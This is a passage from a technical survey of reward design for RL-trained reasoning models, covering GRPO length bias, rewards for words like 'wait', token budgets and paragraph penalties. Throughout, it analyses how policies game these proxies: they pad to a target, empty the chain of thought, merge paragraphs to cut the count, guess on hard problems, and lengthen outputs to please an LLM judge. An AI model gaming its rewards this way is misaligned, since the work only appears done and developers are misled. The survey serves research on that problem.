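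The extra length isn't reward hacking, because the policy gets no reward for it. The cause is in the loss, so removing it requires changing the loss rather than the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. They tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Under standard GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented most of this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without lowering accuracy. Length still rose along with reward under Dr. GRPO, so the bias explains only part of the growth. Because Dr. GRPO changed both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

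Other work agrees on the direction of the bias but not on its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were much longer than correct ones under GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect in GRPO is modest because contributions from good and bad answers roughly balance. It describes a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens, where good answers dominate and outputs become shorter.

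The bias complicates the evidence on length rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, including OpenRLHF, which *Demystifying* used. Its models' answers grew longer even under the plain reward. Unless the loss had been changed, the division by length may have caused some of that growth, as well as some of the padding under the cosine reward. Training with each reward, both with and without the division, would separate its effect from that of the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also trained with GRPO, so its growing answers are weaker evidence of deeper reasoning than they first appeared.

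The KL penalty is another possible cause. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, described in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, answers first became shorter and then longer, but never longer than the base model's. The policy moved closer to the base model as its answers lengthened, so the researchers suspected that the KL penalty was pulling it back toward its original behavior.

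### Paying for "wait" and "however"

A designer who wants more reflection can reward the words that often accompany it. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* tested the reward

**R = min(A, 20) / 20 + C**

where A is the number of times an answer uses "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively", and C is again 1 or −1. The researchers capped the count at 20 to stop the model from simply producing keywords. This was the only one of their five methods that did not noticeably hurt accuracy.

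The cap may explain this better than any improvement in reflection. Twenty keywords make up about 0.2% of a 10,000-token answer, so a policy can get the full bonus without coming near the length limit. Once every answer in a group contains at least 20 keywords, they all get the same bonus, and it has no further effect under GRPO. Long answers could reach that point quickly, since "but" and "however" are common words, so the reward may have been harmless because it soon stopped affecting training. The result is not evidence that the added words introduced useful checks.

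Other experiments show that accuracy and the use of these words can change independently. *Demystifying* reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly with an outcome reward raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.0% to 77.4% but hardly increased its use of "wait", "recheck" or "alternatively". Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained, and found self-reflective phrases in its responses before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced more of these phrases, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

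Researchers still debate where the habit of reflection comes from. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reviews several studies that found reflection or error correction in base models, and one that reports self-verification emerging during reinforcement learning at the trillion-parameter scale. If the base model already uses words of reflection, a keyword bonus can make them more frequent without the policy learning any new way to check its work.

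### Penalising the same words

Some designers have penalized reflection words instead of rewarding them. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, reduced the reward for correct answers that used more reflection words than other correct answers to the same question, and added a penalty for length. They did this because, in two models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, correct answers to AIME problems contained fewer reflection words than wrong ones, and accuracy fell as the count rose. They also found that harder sets of problems drew more of these words, so difficulty could produce this pattern even if reflection did no harm.

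After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs were 53.1% shorter and its average accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points. The larger model's outputs were 35.0% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Some reflection words were evidently unnecessary, but the length penalty may have contributed much of the gain.

Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, adapted this penalty for a different purpose. Mellum 2 is a coding model from JetBrains with 12 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active for each token. One version is meant to answer without a visible chain of thought, but during an early reinforcement learning run it began to reason at length inside its answers. The developers therefore reduced the reward for correct answers that contained words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", in three tiers of increasing severity. They did not apply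 the penalty to the version that is meant to reason before answering.

Near the end of training, answers to mathematics problems contained an average of 7.3 of these words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less sharply, from 0.75 to 0.21, which implies that the average answer was roughly 9,700 characters long without the penalty and 2,900 with it. On a multiplicative scale, shorter answers and less frequent use of the words each account for about half of the twelvefold drop.

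The penalty made the model briefer, as the developers wanted. Removing seven penalised words would barely shorten a 9,700-character answer, so the policy probably also left out some of the reasoning around them. Some of that reasoning may have been useful. In an example from the run without the penalty, the model used "wait" five times in a few lines, and after one of these it considered a special case and correctly ruled it out.

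The word count would fall if a model stopped checking its work, but also if it checked without using any listed word, as Solution A did in the museum problem when it verified its result by a second method. The count therefore can't measure how much checking remained. Mellum 2's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 29.9% to 41.7% during reinforcement learning with the penalty in place, so the model could improve without these words. Comparing the accuracy of the two runs on the same problems would show whether the penalty reduced accuracy, and counting how often each model corrected a mistake would measure reflection more directly.

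### Rewarding reflection that helps

Some researchers have tried to reward useful reflection rather than words such as "wait". *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) scores reflections against five ranked principles. The most basic, truthfulness, requires a reflection to judge the previous step correctly, without inventing errors or approving real ones. Another requires it to propose a correction or a next step. A reflection must satisfy the lower principles before it can earn rewards for the higher ones. If the scoring is accurate, inserting "wait" earns nothing, but judging whether a reflection is truthful is much harder than counting words.

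Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, looked for a signal that needs no judge. They worked mainly on creative writing, where a program has no correct answer to check, and used a reference response for each prompt. After each segment of reasoning, they measured how probable the policy considered that response. A segment counts as productive reflection if it contains a word or phrase such as "wait", "but" or "let me think" and the reference response has become more probable. With n productive segments, the reward is

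**R = tanh(n / τ)**

where τ is a constant that sets how quickly the reward levels off. The reward is 0.76 when n equals τ and 0.96 when n is twice τ, so further reflections soon earn almost nothing.

This is harder to game than a plain keyword count, because an empty "wait" should not make the reference response more probable. Jiang and colleagues made the rule ignore the size of the increase to stop the policy from exploiting fluctuations in probability, but a tiny chance increase therefore counts as much as one from a real insight. If the probability moved up and down at random, about half of all segments would qualify, and adding "but" to more of them would raise the reward until it levelled off. The reference response is also a proxy, since a good story may look nothing like it.

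The full training procedure raised Llama-3.1-8B's average benchmark score from 18.47 to 40.97, with other language models grading the writing. The procedure also included fine-tuning on 20,000 synthetic examples and a second reward based on the reference response, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reflection reward.

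## Rewards for shorter reasoning and token budgets

Penalising words such as "wait" shortens a chain of thought indirectly. Designers who mainly want to save computing time usually penalise the number of tokens directly. Some set a *token budget*, a target or limit for the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning. Others compare each answer's length with the lengths of other answers to the same question. Some of these rules still reward further cuts after all the useful ones have been made.

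In the formulas below, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the answer's length in tokens, and T is the budget.

### What each rule pays for

L1, a method that Aggarwal and Welleck published in 2025, lets the user choose how long a model thinks. The prompt states a target length, and the reward falls as the answer misses it in either direction. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, applied nearly the same rule to a model with 32 billion parameters:

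**R = C − α · |T − L|**

With α set to 0.0003, missing the target length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and missing it by 3,333 tokens cancels nearly all of the reward for a correct answer. If the target is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 6,000 tokens gets −0.2, which is lower than the 0 given to a wrong answer of exactly 2,000 tokens.

Even so, the model did not learn to keep to its budget. In one run the targets ranged from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, and in the other from 2,000 to 10,000. The reward for correct answers rose clearly in both, but the length penalty shrank much more slowly than in trials with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The runs may have been too short, or α too small. Jaghouar and colleagues tested the final model only with the 10,000-token target. It scored 78.8% on AIME 2024, against 76.6% for QwQ-32B, the model they started from.

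A tolerance band gives a bonus whenever the length falls within a set distance of the budget. Inside the band, the policy can fit the length to the problem without losing the bonus. A length just outside the band gets no more reward than one far outside it, so the reward does not guide the policy towards the band. DeepSeek-R1 struggled to follow token budgets given in its prompt, so Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) ran a small study of budget rewards in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, including a tolerance-band rule called MaxDiff. Their results suggested that training a model to respect a budget involves a trade-off with accuracy.

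Other rules have no fixed budget and judge length relative to the group. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a reward of this kind. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, write it in terms of ℓ, which is 0 for the shortest answer in the group and 1 for the longest:

**R = 1 + α (0.5 − ℓ) for a correct answer**

**R = min(0, α (0.5 − ℓ)) for a wrong answer**

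A correct answer gains reward if it is shorter than the midpoint of the group's range of lengths and loses reward if it is longer, while a wrong answer can lose reward but never gain it. ShorterBetter, another group-relative method, treats the length of the shortest correct answer in the group as the ideal and penalises longer answers.

A hard cut-off is simpler:

**R = C if L ≤ T, and 0 otherwise**

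ThinkPrune trains a model under a token limit and tightens it in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Under the 2,000-token limit, a correct answer of 1,999 tokens earns the same reward as one of 500, so once every answer fits, the reward no longer depends on length.

All these rules can press as hard on an easy question as on a difficult one. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, proposed the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) to change that. If a share p of the n answers to a question are correct, the reward is

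**R = C − β · L · max(p, 1/n)**

Each token therefore costs up to n times as much on a question the policy always solves as on one it never solves.

GRPO can undo this scaling. The factor max(p, 1/n) is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels along with β when all the answers are correct or all are wrong. On a question the policy never solves, the update would favour the shortest wrong answers at full strength, although ALP is meant to penalise length least on such questions. The small constant in the denominator can restore part of the difference. With Xiang and colleagues' β of 0.0000001, a constant of 0.0001, and 16 answers whose lengths have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, the pressure on length is 67% of full strength when all the answers are correct and 11% when all are wrong. With a much smaller constant, both figures approach 100%.

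Xiang and colleagues' comparison does not establish how much the scaling contributes. Their trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before training. But a model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which has the same weight for every question and applies only to correct answers, reached 4.57 times. Groups in which every answer is correct are most common on easy questions, so even an unscaled penalty should shorten easy answers most. The two models also had different starting points and training data, so the difference between their ratios is hard to interpret.

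### One question under two rewards

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a competition problem. Answer A is a clean derivation, B is the same derivation with a check, C is a quick wrong guess, and D is a long attempt that fails. The table shows their scores under the target-length rule (T = 3,000, α = 0.0003) and the Kimi rule (α = 0.4).

| Answer | Tokens | Correct | Target reward | Target advantage | Kimi reward | Kimi advantage |
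|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | Yes | 0.40 | +0.55 | 1.13 | +1.13 |
| B | 3,000 | Yes | 1.00 | +1.35 | 0.97 | +0.84 |
| C | 200 | No | −0.84 | −1.11 | 0.00 | −0.82 |
| D | 5,000 | No | −0.60 | −0.79 | −0.20 | −1.16 |

The target rule gives B a higher reward than A, while the Kimi rule does the reverse. Both can also give a worse version of A a higher reward than the original. Under the target rule, adding 2,000 tokens of filler to A would raise its reward from 0.40 to 1.00. Under the Kimi rule, cutting A to 200 tokens by deleting the derivation would raise its reward from 1.13 to 1.20. For failures, the target rule penalises the quick guess more than the long attempt, whereas the Kimi rule penalises the long attempt more.

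### Meeting the budget without efficient reasoning

The clearest documented failure is an empty chain of thought. Wu, Cao and colleagues, who argue for penalising paragraphs instead of tokens, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ShorterBetter. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was stable for about 200 steps, then declined as its outputs shrank. The outputs were still getting shorter after about 600 steps, and eventually the model wrote only its opening and closing thinking tags, with blank lines between them. The evidence is a set of training curves from proponents of a rival method, but it agrees with the collapse that Lee and colleagues saw when they gave Qwen3-1.7B a bonus for short correct answers.

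ShorterBetter is prone to this because its ideal length changes during training. Once the shortest correct answer has become typical, chance variation produces a shorter one, which becomes the new ideal. This slows down only when short answers start to be wrong. On easy questions, that may not happen until the model has stopped thinking, and the habit can then spread to questions where thinking matters. Wu, Xu and colleagues found that a preference for short answers can spread, since models they trained only on mathematics also wrote shorter answers to programming problems.

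A model may also give an answer with no derivation, either inside the tags or after them. Wu, Xu and colleagues accidentally produced something close to this when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with a cut-off of 4,000 tokens. In one variant, they left all wrong answers out of the update, so the policy learned only from short correct answers, which earned 1, and long correct answers, which earned 0. After about 400 steps, its output length collapsed and its next-token choices became far more random. They conclude that the model abandoned reasoning entirely. The same thing happened when they left out long correct answers and short wrong ones, so that every rewarded answer was short and every punished one was long.

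Wu, Cao and colleagues report a milder case. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a penalty on tokens, and its average response on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 508 tokens to 92, while its score fell from 85.6% to 66.6%. A short derivation can fit in 92 tokens, as the museum problem shows, so we can't tell from the average how many answers had no derivation.

Several of these rules could plausibly lead policies to guess on hard problems, but the evidence for this is indirect. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, spending another 500 tokens increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, which it rarely does on a hard problem. The Kimi rule creates a similar incentive when all the answers in a group are wrong, because answers in the shorter half of the length range get 0 and longer ones get less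 than 0.

Wu, Xu and colleagues saw output length and accuracy collapse when they trained only on questions that the model solved in at most half of eight attempts. They attribute this to a length penalty on wrong answers, but their formula gives every wrong answer 0, whatever its length. A better explanation, given in their appendix, is that rewards become scarce and normalisation magnifies them. A rewarded answer's advantage is three times as large when a quarter of the group earns the reward as when three quarters do. On a hard question, many sound solutions exceed the length limit and earn nothing, so the few rewarded answers are more likely to be short, and some will be lucky guesses. Counting correct answers that lack a valid derivation would show how common such guesses are.

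Xiang and colleagues found another possible sign of giving up. On some test sets, L1-Max, a version of L1 that treats the budget as a maximum, used fewer tokens on the hardest problems than on moderately hard ones. It may have guessed, or it may have followed a wrong approach that ended quickly.

A policy can also exploit a length target in the opposite way, by padding its answer to reach it. L1-Exact was trained with a reward for hitting the target exactly. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it used about 2,900 to 3,000 tokens at every level of difficulty, and it used 1.01 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones. For the model it was trained from, that ratio was 2.41. Easy problems seldom need 3,000 tokens, so L1-Exact probably padded its answers. But the tests measured only the length of these answers, and some of the extra text may have been useful checking.

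A policy trained to a token budget could move its reasoning outside the counted span, though this has not yet been observed. If the reward counts only the tokens between the thinking tags, the policy could leave that block empty and write the derivation in its final answer, using just as many tokens in total. In the closest observed case, reasoning appeared inside Mellum 2's answers, but no token budget had caused it. Jaghouar and colleagues avoided the problem by counting the whole output.

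A policy can also start exceeding a length limit if overlong answers have no effect on training. In another variant, Wu, Xu and colleagues excluded every answer above 4,000 tokens from training, whether right or wrong. After about 200 steps, the model began to write overlong answers, nearly all of them incorrect. They call this hacking, but it earned no extra reward. More likely, the updates kept lowering the probability of short wrong answers but never that of long ones.

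### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* gives the most direct evidence on how far shortening can go. The researchers trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, keeping each model's training setup largely the same while varying the type or strength of the length control. They tested the resulting policies, which differed in average output length, on four sets of mathematics problems and, for one model, on programming.

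In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. This was clearest for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best ALP-trained policy scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the policy without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also did best at an intermediate length on all four mathematics sets. Doubling this model's length limit during testing from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens didn't remove the decline, so truncation was not the main cause. The pattern also held when policies were compared after equal computing time, so the weakness of very short answers didn't come from less training.

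On AIME 2025, the hardest set, accuracy instead kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger one. The smaller model trained without a penalty also matched or slightly beat the best penalised policy on the other sets. In these cases, accuracy may peak at lengths greater than those tested.

The researchers sampled many answers to each problem. As average reasoning length grew, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but a larger share of individual answers differed from it. Suppose one policy's most common answer is correct on 60% of problems, and 90% of its answers to each problem match the most common one. At least 54% of its individual answers are then correct. If a policy with longer reasoning has a correct most common answer on 80% of problems, but only 60% of its answers match,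 that minimum falls to 48%. A user who samples one answer would probably do better with the policy that reasons more briefly, while a user who takes a majority vote would prefer the other.

The best length also depends on how many tokens the user allows. Wu, Xu and colleagues tested each model with limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. Models trained with the Kimi reward did best at 2,000 tokens, because the reward had made their answers short enough to fit. At 32,000, their accuracy stagnated or collapsed. Laser, which adds a bonus for correct answers under a target length, reduced accuracy at 32,000 early in training, but accuracy later recovered. Testing at only one limit could therefore make either reward look better.

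In their training runs, average length first fell quickly, from around 6,000 tokens to around 2,000. It then levelled off, while accuracy kept changing and often recovered. This is another reason not to judge a penalty from its first few hundred steps, although ShorterBetter shows that a longer run can also make things worse.

Marjanović and colleagues found a similar peak in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so the pattern is not confined to small models. For each mathematics problem, accuracy was highest within a certain range of lengths, and longer chains of thought were substantially less accurate. But the study compared different attempts by one fixed model, and an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. The comparison between separately trained policies is therefore better evidence about what a length penalty does.

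### Large savings at little cost

Many penalties have greatly reduced token use without the failures described above. The table gives results before and after training. Each AIME test has 30 problems.

| Rule | Model | Test | Accuracy | Average tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShorterBetter | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 91.8% → 90.4% | 4,053 → 1,086 | Wu, Cao and colleagues |
| ShorterBetter | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 53.3% → 43.3% | 14,839 → 4,939 | Wu, Cao and colleagues |
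| ShorterBetter | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 83.8% → 68.2% | 5,794 → 1,029 | Wu, Cao and colleagues |
| Arora and Zanette | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 53.3% → 53.3% | 14,839 → 9,798 | Wu, Cao and colleagues |
| ALP | DeepScaleR-1.5B | MATH-500 | 81% → 80% | 2,326 → 646 | Xiang and colleagues |
| Hard cut-off | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 65.8% → 67.1% | 17,900 → 12,800 | Wu, Xu and colleagues |
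| Hard cut-off | Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2025 | 60.8% → 60.8% | 6,900 → 5,100 | Wu, Xu and colleagues |

The same rule can do almost no harm or a lot. ShorterBetter, which emptied the chain of thought in a long run, also produced a 7-billion-parameter model that kept almost all its accuracy on MATH-500 with about a quarter of the tokens. The smaller model lost far more accuracy. The 15.6-point drop on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, is stronger evidence than the ten-point drop on AIME 2024, which amounts to three problems.

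Wu, Xu and colleagues tried the hard cut-off on six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. They sampled 24 answers per question and chose relatively easy training questions, so that correct answers within the limit would be common. For most of the models, they also set the cut-off equal to the maximum length during training. Average accuracy held or improved in all six models. In the smallest, it rose from 13.3% to 24.6% while average length fell from 14,900 tokens to 8,900. Three of the larger models may have become slightly worse in a way the average doesn't show, since they solved fewer problems at least once when given eight attempts at each. The largest drop was in the 30-billion-parameter model, from 83.3% to 76.7%, a difference of two problems.

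The ALP results probably make the penalty look better than it is. Xiang and colleagues stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens, and the original DeepScaleR-1.5B averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME problems, so many of its answers were probably cut off. That makes its 22% accuracy there a weak baseline for the trained model's 24%. On MATH-500 the original model's answers averaged well under the limit, so the reduction in tokens there is more convincing. Xiang and colleagues also trained for only 100 steps, whereas the collapse under ShorterBetter took hundreds. Steps in different experiments aren't directly comparable, but a run this short can't establish that ALP remains safe with more training.

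Some of the text that ALP removed was clearly waste. Repeated phrases, calculations and questions fell from 269 per answer to 126, roughly in line with total length, which fell to 49% of its earlier level. Words that suggest checking or backtracking fell proportionally more, from 7.1 to 2.4 per answer for checking and from 34.9 to 13.3 for backtracking. As with Mellum 2, these word counts don't establish that the model checked less, but a loss on problems that need careful checking might not show in its overall accuracy.

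### A length term that guards against another proxy

Sometimes a length reward is used to prevent gaming. In *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), the task was to write instructions for everyday goals, such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker. No program can check such instructions by carrying them out, so the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model as a judge. The judge compares the instructions with a reference procedure and checks for any failure that would prevent someone from achieving the goal. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators 80.5% of the time on a sample of 200 procedures.

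Their reward combined the judge's verdict, a format check, and a term for staying close to the reference procedure's length. With all three, Qwen3-4B's score on their benchmark rose from 30.29 to 43.52. When they removed the length term, the score reached 54.41, and average length rose from 98 tokens to 130. Across the models they trained without the length term, outputs grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times the references' length.

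Chang, Lo and colleagues regard the additional gain as length gaming, since language-model judges tend to favour longer text. Some of the gain could be genuine, because this benchmark counts missing times, quantities and temperatures as failures, and supplying them takes words. Human ratings of both sets of instructions would show how much of the extra 10.89 points came from better instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored the models trained with the length reward as improved, so those gains do not depend on the quirks of the judge used in training.

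## Rewards that count segments, steps and tags

A token penalty lowers the reward equally for a useful line of algebra and a repetition of the same length. Some designers therefore count larger units, hoping the policy will drop redundant steps but explain the rest as fully as necessary. This requires a program that divides reasoning into steps, but the available programs only find segments.

### How a program finds a "step"

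The simplest method splits the text at blank lines and counts the paragraphs. Wu and colleagues use it in Step Pruner, which they propose in *Beyond Token Length*. They also tried three alternatives. One counted sentences, and another split the text wherever one of ten words appeared, including "wait", "but", "check" and "maybe". The third used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and merged paragraphs whose embeddings were similar.

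Other designers have the policy mark its own segments. In *Short Chains, Deep Thoughts*, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in numbered lists, so a program only has to count the items. *Think in Blocks* (2025) describes a policy that states in a tag how many blocks of reasoning it will write and then writes them.

The table applies some of these methods to the two solutions of the museum problem.

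| Method | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting at blank lines | 1 | 5 |
| Splitting into sentences | 4 | 6 |
| Splitting at connective words | 1 | 3 |
| Counting step tags | 0 | 5 |
| Counting steps by hand | 5 | 3 |

All four automatic methods give Solution B the higher count, although Solution A has more steps. Splitting at connective words gives the right number for Solution B, but only because "wait" happens to come before its second and third steps.

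A language model can count steps by meaning, but running one on every answer would slow training and give the policy a learned proxy to exploit. Wu and colleagues used one only to check their paragraph count, and found the correlation of 0.661. They calculated it within each of 40 questions in mathematics, science and programming, with 50 answers per question, which is the relevant comparison for GRPO. The answers came from a model that had never been penalized for paragraphs, so the correlation may be lower once training has changed how the model uses blank lines.

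### Step Pruner

For a correct answer with S paragraphs, Step Pruner's reward is

**R = 1 − β (S − S\*)**

where S\* is the smallest number of paragraphs in any correct answer in the group. A wrong answer gets 0 if it has S\* paragraphs or fewer, and loses β for each paragraph beyond that. (Wu and colleagues also write that they remove the paragraph term from all wrong answers, which contradicts their formula.) They skip any group that contains no correct answer.

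The table shows a group of four answers, the group size Wu and colleagues used, with their usual β of 0.01 and with 0.1.

| Answer | Paragraphs | Reward, β = 0.01 | Advantage, β = 0.01 | Reward, β = 0.1 | Advantage, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 1.0 | +0.82 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Correct | 20 | 0.9 | +0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 30 | 0.8 | +0.32 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Wrong | 10 | 0 | −1.70 | 0 | 0 |

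With β at 0.01, all three correct answers become more likely and the wrong one becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, the longest correct answer ranks below the wrong one. The update makes that correct answer less likely and has no direct effect on the wrong one. At this β, 10 extra paragraphs cancel a correct answer's advantage over a short wrong one, compared with 100 at the lower β.

The policy could also raise the reward of the 30-paragraph answer by deleting 20 of its blank lines, without changing a word. The reward would rise from 0.8 to 1 at the lower β and from −1 to 1 at the higher one. Deleting 20 paragraphs would raise the reward by the same amount, but the policy would have to choose redundant ones to keep the answer correct.

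The incentive to use fewer paragraphs continues below 10. If one correct answer uses a single paragraph, S\* becomes 1, and the reward for the 10-paragraph answer drops to 0.91 or 0.1. The target moves during training, as it does in ShorterBetter, which eventually led to an empty chain of thought. But a policy can reach Step Pruner's minimum by putting all its reasoning in one long paragraph, so the easiest way to game this reward does less damage.

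### Pruning first, merging later

During training, the policy removed paragraphs in both ways. At first, it wrote fewer, slightly longer paragraphs, and total output shrank. Later, paragraphs grew much longer and total output levelled off, because the policy was putting several steps into one paragraph. Wu and colleagues say the number of paragraphs levelled off too, but it must still have been falling if paragraphs were getting longer while total length stayed constant.

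The policy probably dropped detours before it merged paragraphs because of what varied between the sampled answers. An untrained reasoning model often takes a detour in one answer and not in another, so the answers with the fewest paragraphs tend to be the ones without detours. Once few detours remain, formatting accounts for more of the variation in paragraph count, and the reward increasingly favors merged paragraphs.

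The strength of the penalty affected this order. When Wu and colleagues set β to 0.1, the policy merged steps early in training, before it had removed much redundant text, and its final answers were longer than with a smaller β. In the worked example, this β makes a correct answer with many paragraphs score lower than a wrong one, so the policy has a strong incentive to reduce the number of paragraphs quickly, and the quickest way is to delete blank lines.

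Training was stable and final lengths were similar for values of β from 0.01 down to 0.0001. This fits the earlier calculation, in which β cancels whenever every answer in a group is correct. Such groups are common when each group has only four answers. If each answer has a 90% chance of being correct, 66% of groups of four are entirely correct, compared with 19% of groups of 16.

Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed high for every β that Wu and colleagues tried, including 0.1, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the merging. The main drawback of merging is that people may find the reasoning harder to read, as they acknowledge.

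### When to stop training

Wu and colleagues stop training when the average output length in tokens no longer falls. Token length works as a signal because Step Pruner's reward does not include it. Removing a redundant paragraph shortens the output, but deleting a blank line barely changes its length.

The rule works best if pruning ends before merging begins. If the two overlap, total length can keep falling after the policy has started learning to merge. If merging comes first, as it did with β at 0.1, length may level off while much of the redundant text remains. Stopping then would leave the developer with a policy that has learned little except how to merge.

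Average paragraph length distinguishes pruning from merging more directly. An answer with 30 paragraphs of 50 tokens each has 1,500 tokens. Pruning it to 10 paragraphs leaves 500 tokens, still 50 per paragraph, while merging it into 10 paragraphs keeps all 1,500, or 150 per paragraph. A developer could watch for when paragraph length starts to rise quickly, although some of the increase may come from fuller explanations.

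### What the paragraph penalty achieved

Wu and colleagues tested Step Pruner mainly on reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 4,053 | 53.3% | 14,839 |
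| Outcome reward only | 93.0% | 3,009 | 53.3% | 9,222 |
| With paragraph penalty | 92.0% | 1,353 | 50.0% | 4,502 |
| With token penalty | 64.2% | 598 | 40.0% | 3,165 |
| With both penalties | 72.0% | 502 | 40.0% | 3,002 |

Step Pruner used about 70% fewer tokens than the original model on AIME 2024, but a reward for correctness alone produced more than half of that reduction. This is probably because training cut off every answer at 8,000 tokens and unfinished answers received no reward, so the correctness reward already worked like a hard limit on length. Compared with the correctness-only run, the paragraph penalty still reduced token use on MATH-500 by 55% and accuracy by one percentage point.

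The two penalties had very different strengths, so the gap between 92.0% and 64.2% on MATH-500 doesn't by itself show that counting paragraphs is much safer than counting tokens. Each token reduced the reward by 0.001 and each paragraph by 0.01, which made the token penalty stronger for any paragraph of more than 10 tokens. It took 1,000 extra tokens or 100 extra paragraphs to cancel the entire reward for a correct answer.

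Better-tuned token penalties came much closer to Step Pruner in the same tests. On MATH-500, ShorterBetter scored 1.6 points, or eight problems, below Step Pruner and used 267 fewer tokens per answer. Arora and Zanette's penalty reached 91.6% with 2,403 tokens. Step Pruner's advantage was larger for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where it scored 86.0%, 17.8 points above ShorterBetter, with 1,779 tokens.

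The comparison of segmentation methods has a similar weakness. The embedding method, which merges similar paragraphs before counting them, reduced length the least, to about 2,500 tokens on MATH-500. Counting tokens reduced it to below 1,000 but greatly lowered accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller units shorten answers more but usually lower accuracy. However, an answer contains more sentences than paragraphs, so the same β penalizes it more when the program counts sentences. The embedding method may also save little because the program counts a paragraph and its repetition as one, so deleting the repetition doesn't reduce the penalty.

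Other runs each left out one part of the reward. Without the reward for correctness, accuracy fell to 8.8% on MATH-500 and to zero on AIME 2024, where the average answer shrank to 542 tokens. A policy can write few paragraphs without solving anything, so the paragraph term is useful only alongside a check on the answer.

Wu and colleagues' full method skips groups in which every answer is wrong. Training on such a group favours the wrong answer with the fewest paragraphs. When they included these groups, accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.4%, 13.6 points lower than with the full method. This suggests that these groups can do real harm, although the result comes from a single run.

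Wu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 classify each sentence of the reasoning before and after training. The share of sentences that advanced the solution or carried out calculations rose, while the share that explored alternatives or checked earlier work fell. Because the answers were also about two-thirds shorter, the total amount of checking fell by more than two-thirds. Gemini classed 21% of Step Pruner's text as checking, compared with 13% of ShorterBetter's.

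The remaining checks were not always sound. In one example from Wu and colleagues, Step Pruner's model had to multiply two complex numbers. It got the sign of the imaginary part wrong in both, which swapped the two numbers and left their product unchanged. It then wrote that it would double-check, but it repeated the wrong values and accepted them, citing a false rule that (a + b)(a − b) equals a² + b². The final answer was correct, so this reasoning would have earned the full outcome reward. One example can't show whether the paragraph penalty made such errors more common, but neither part of the reward would have discouraged this one.

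### A bonus for every search

Some rewards favor more units instead of fewer. For example, Ahmadi and colleagues' automated search for reward functions produced one that gave 3 points for at least three lines of thinking. That bonus is capped, but a fixed reward for each additional unit lets the policy keep increasing its reward by producing more units.

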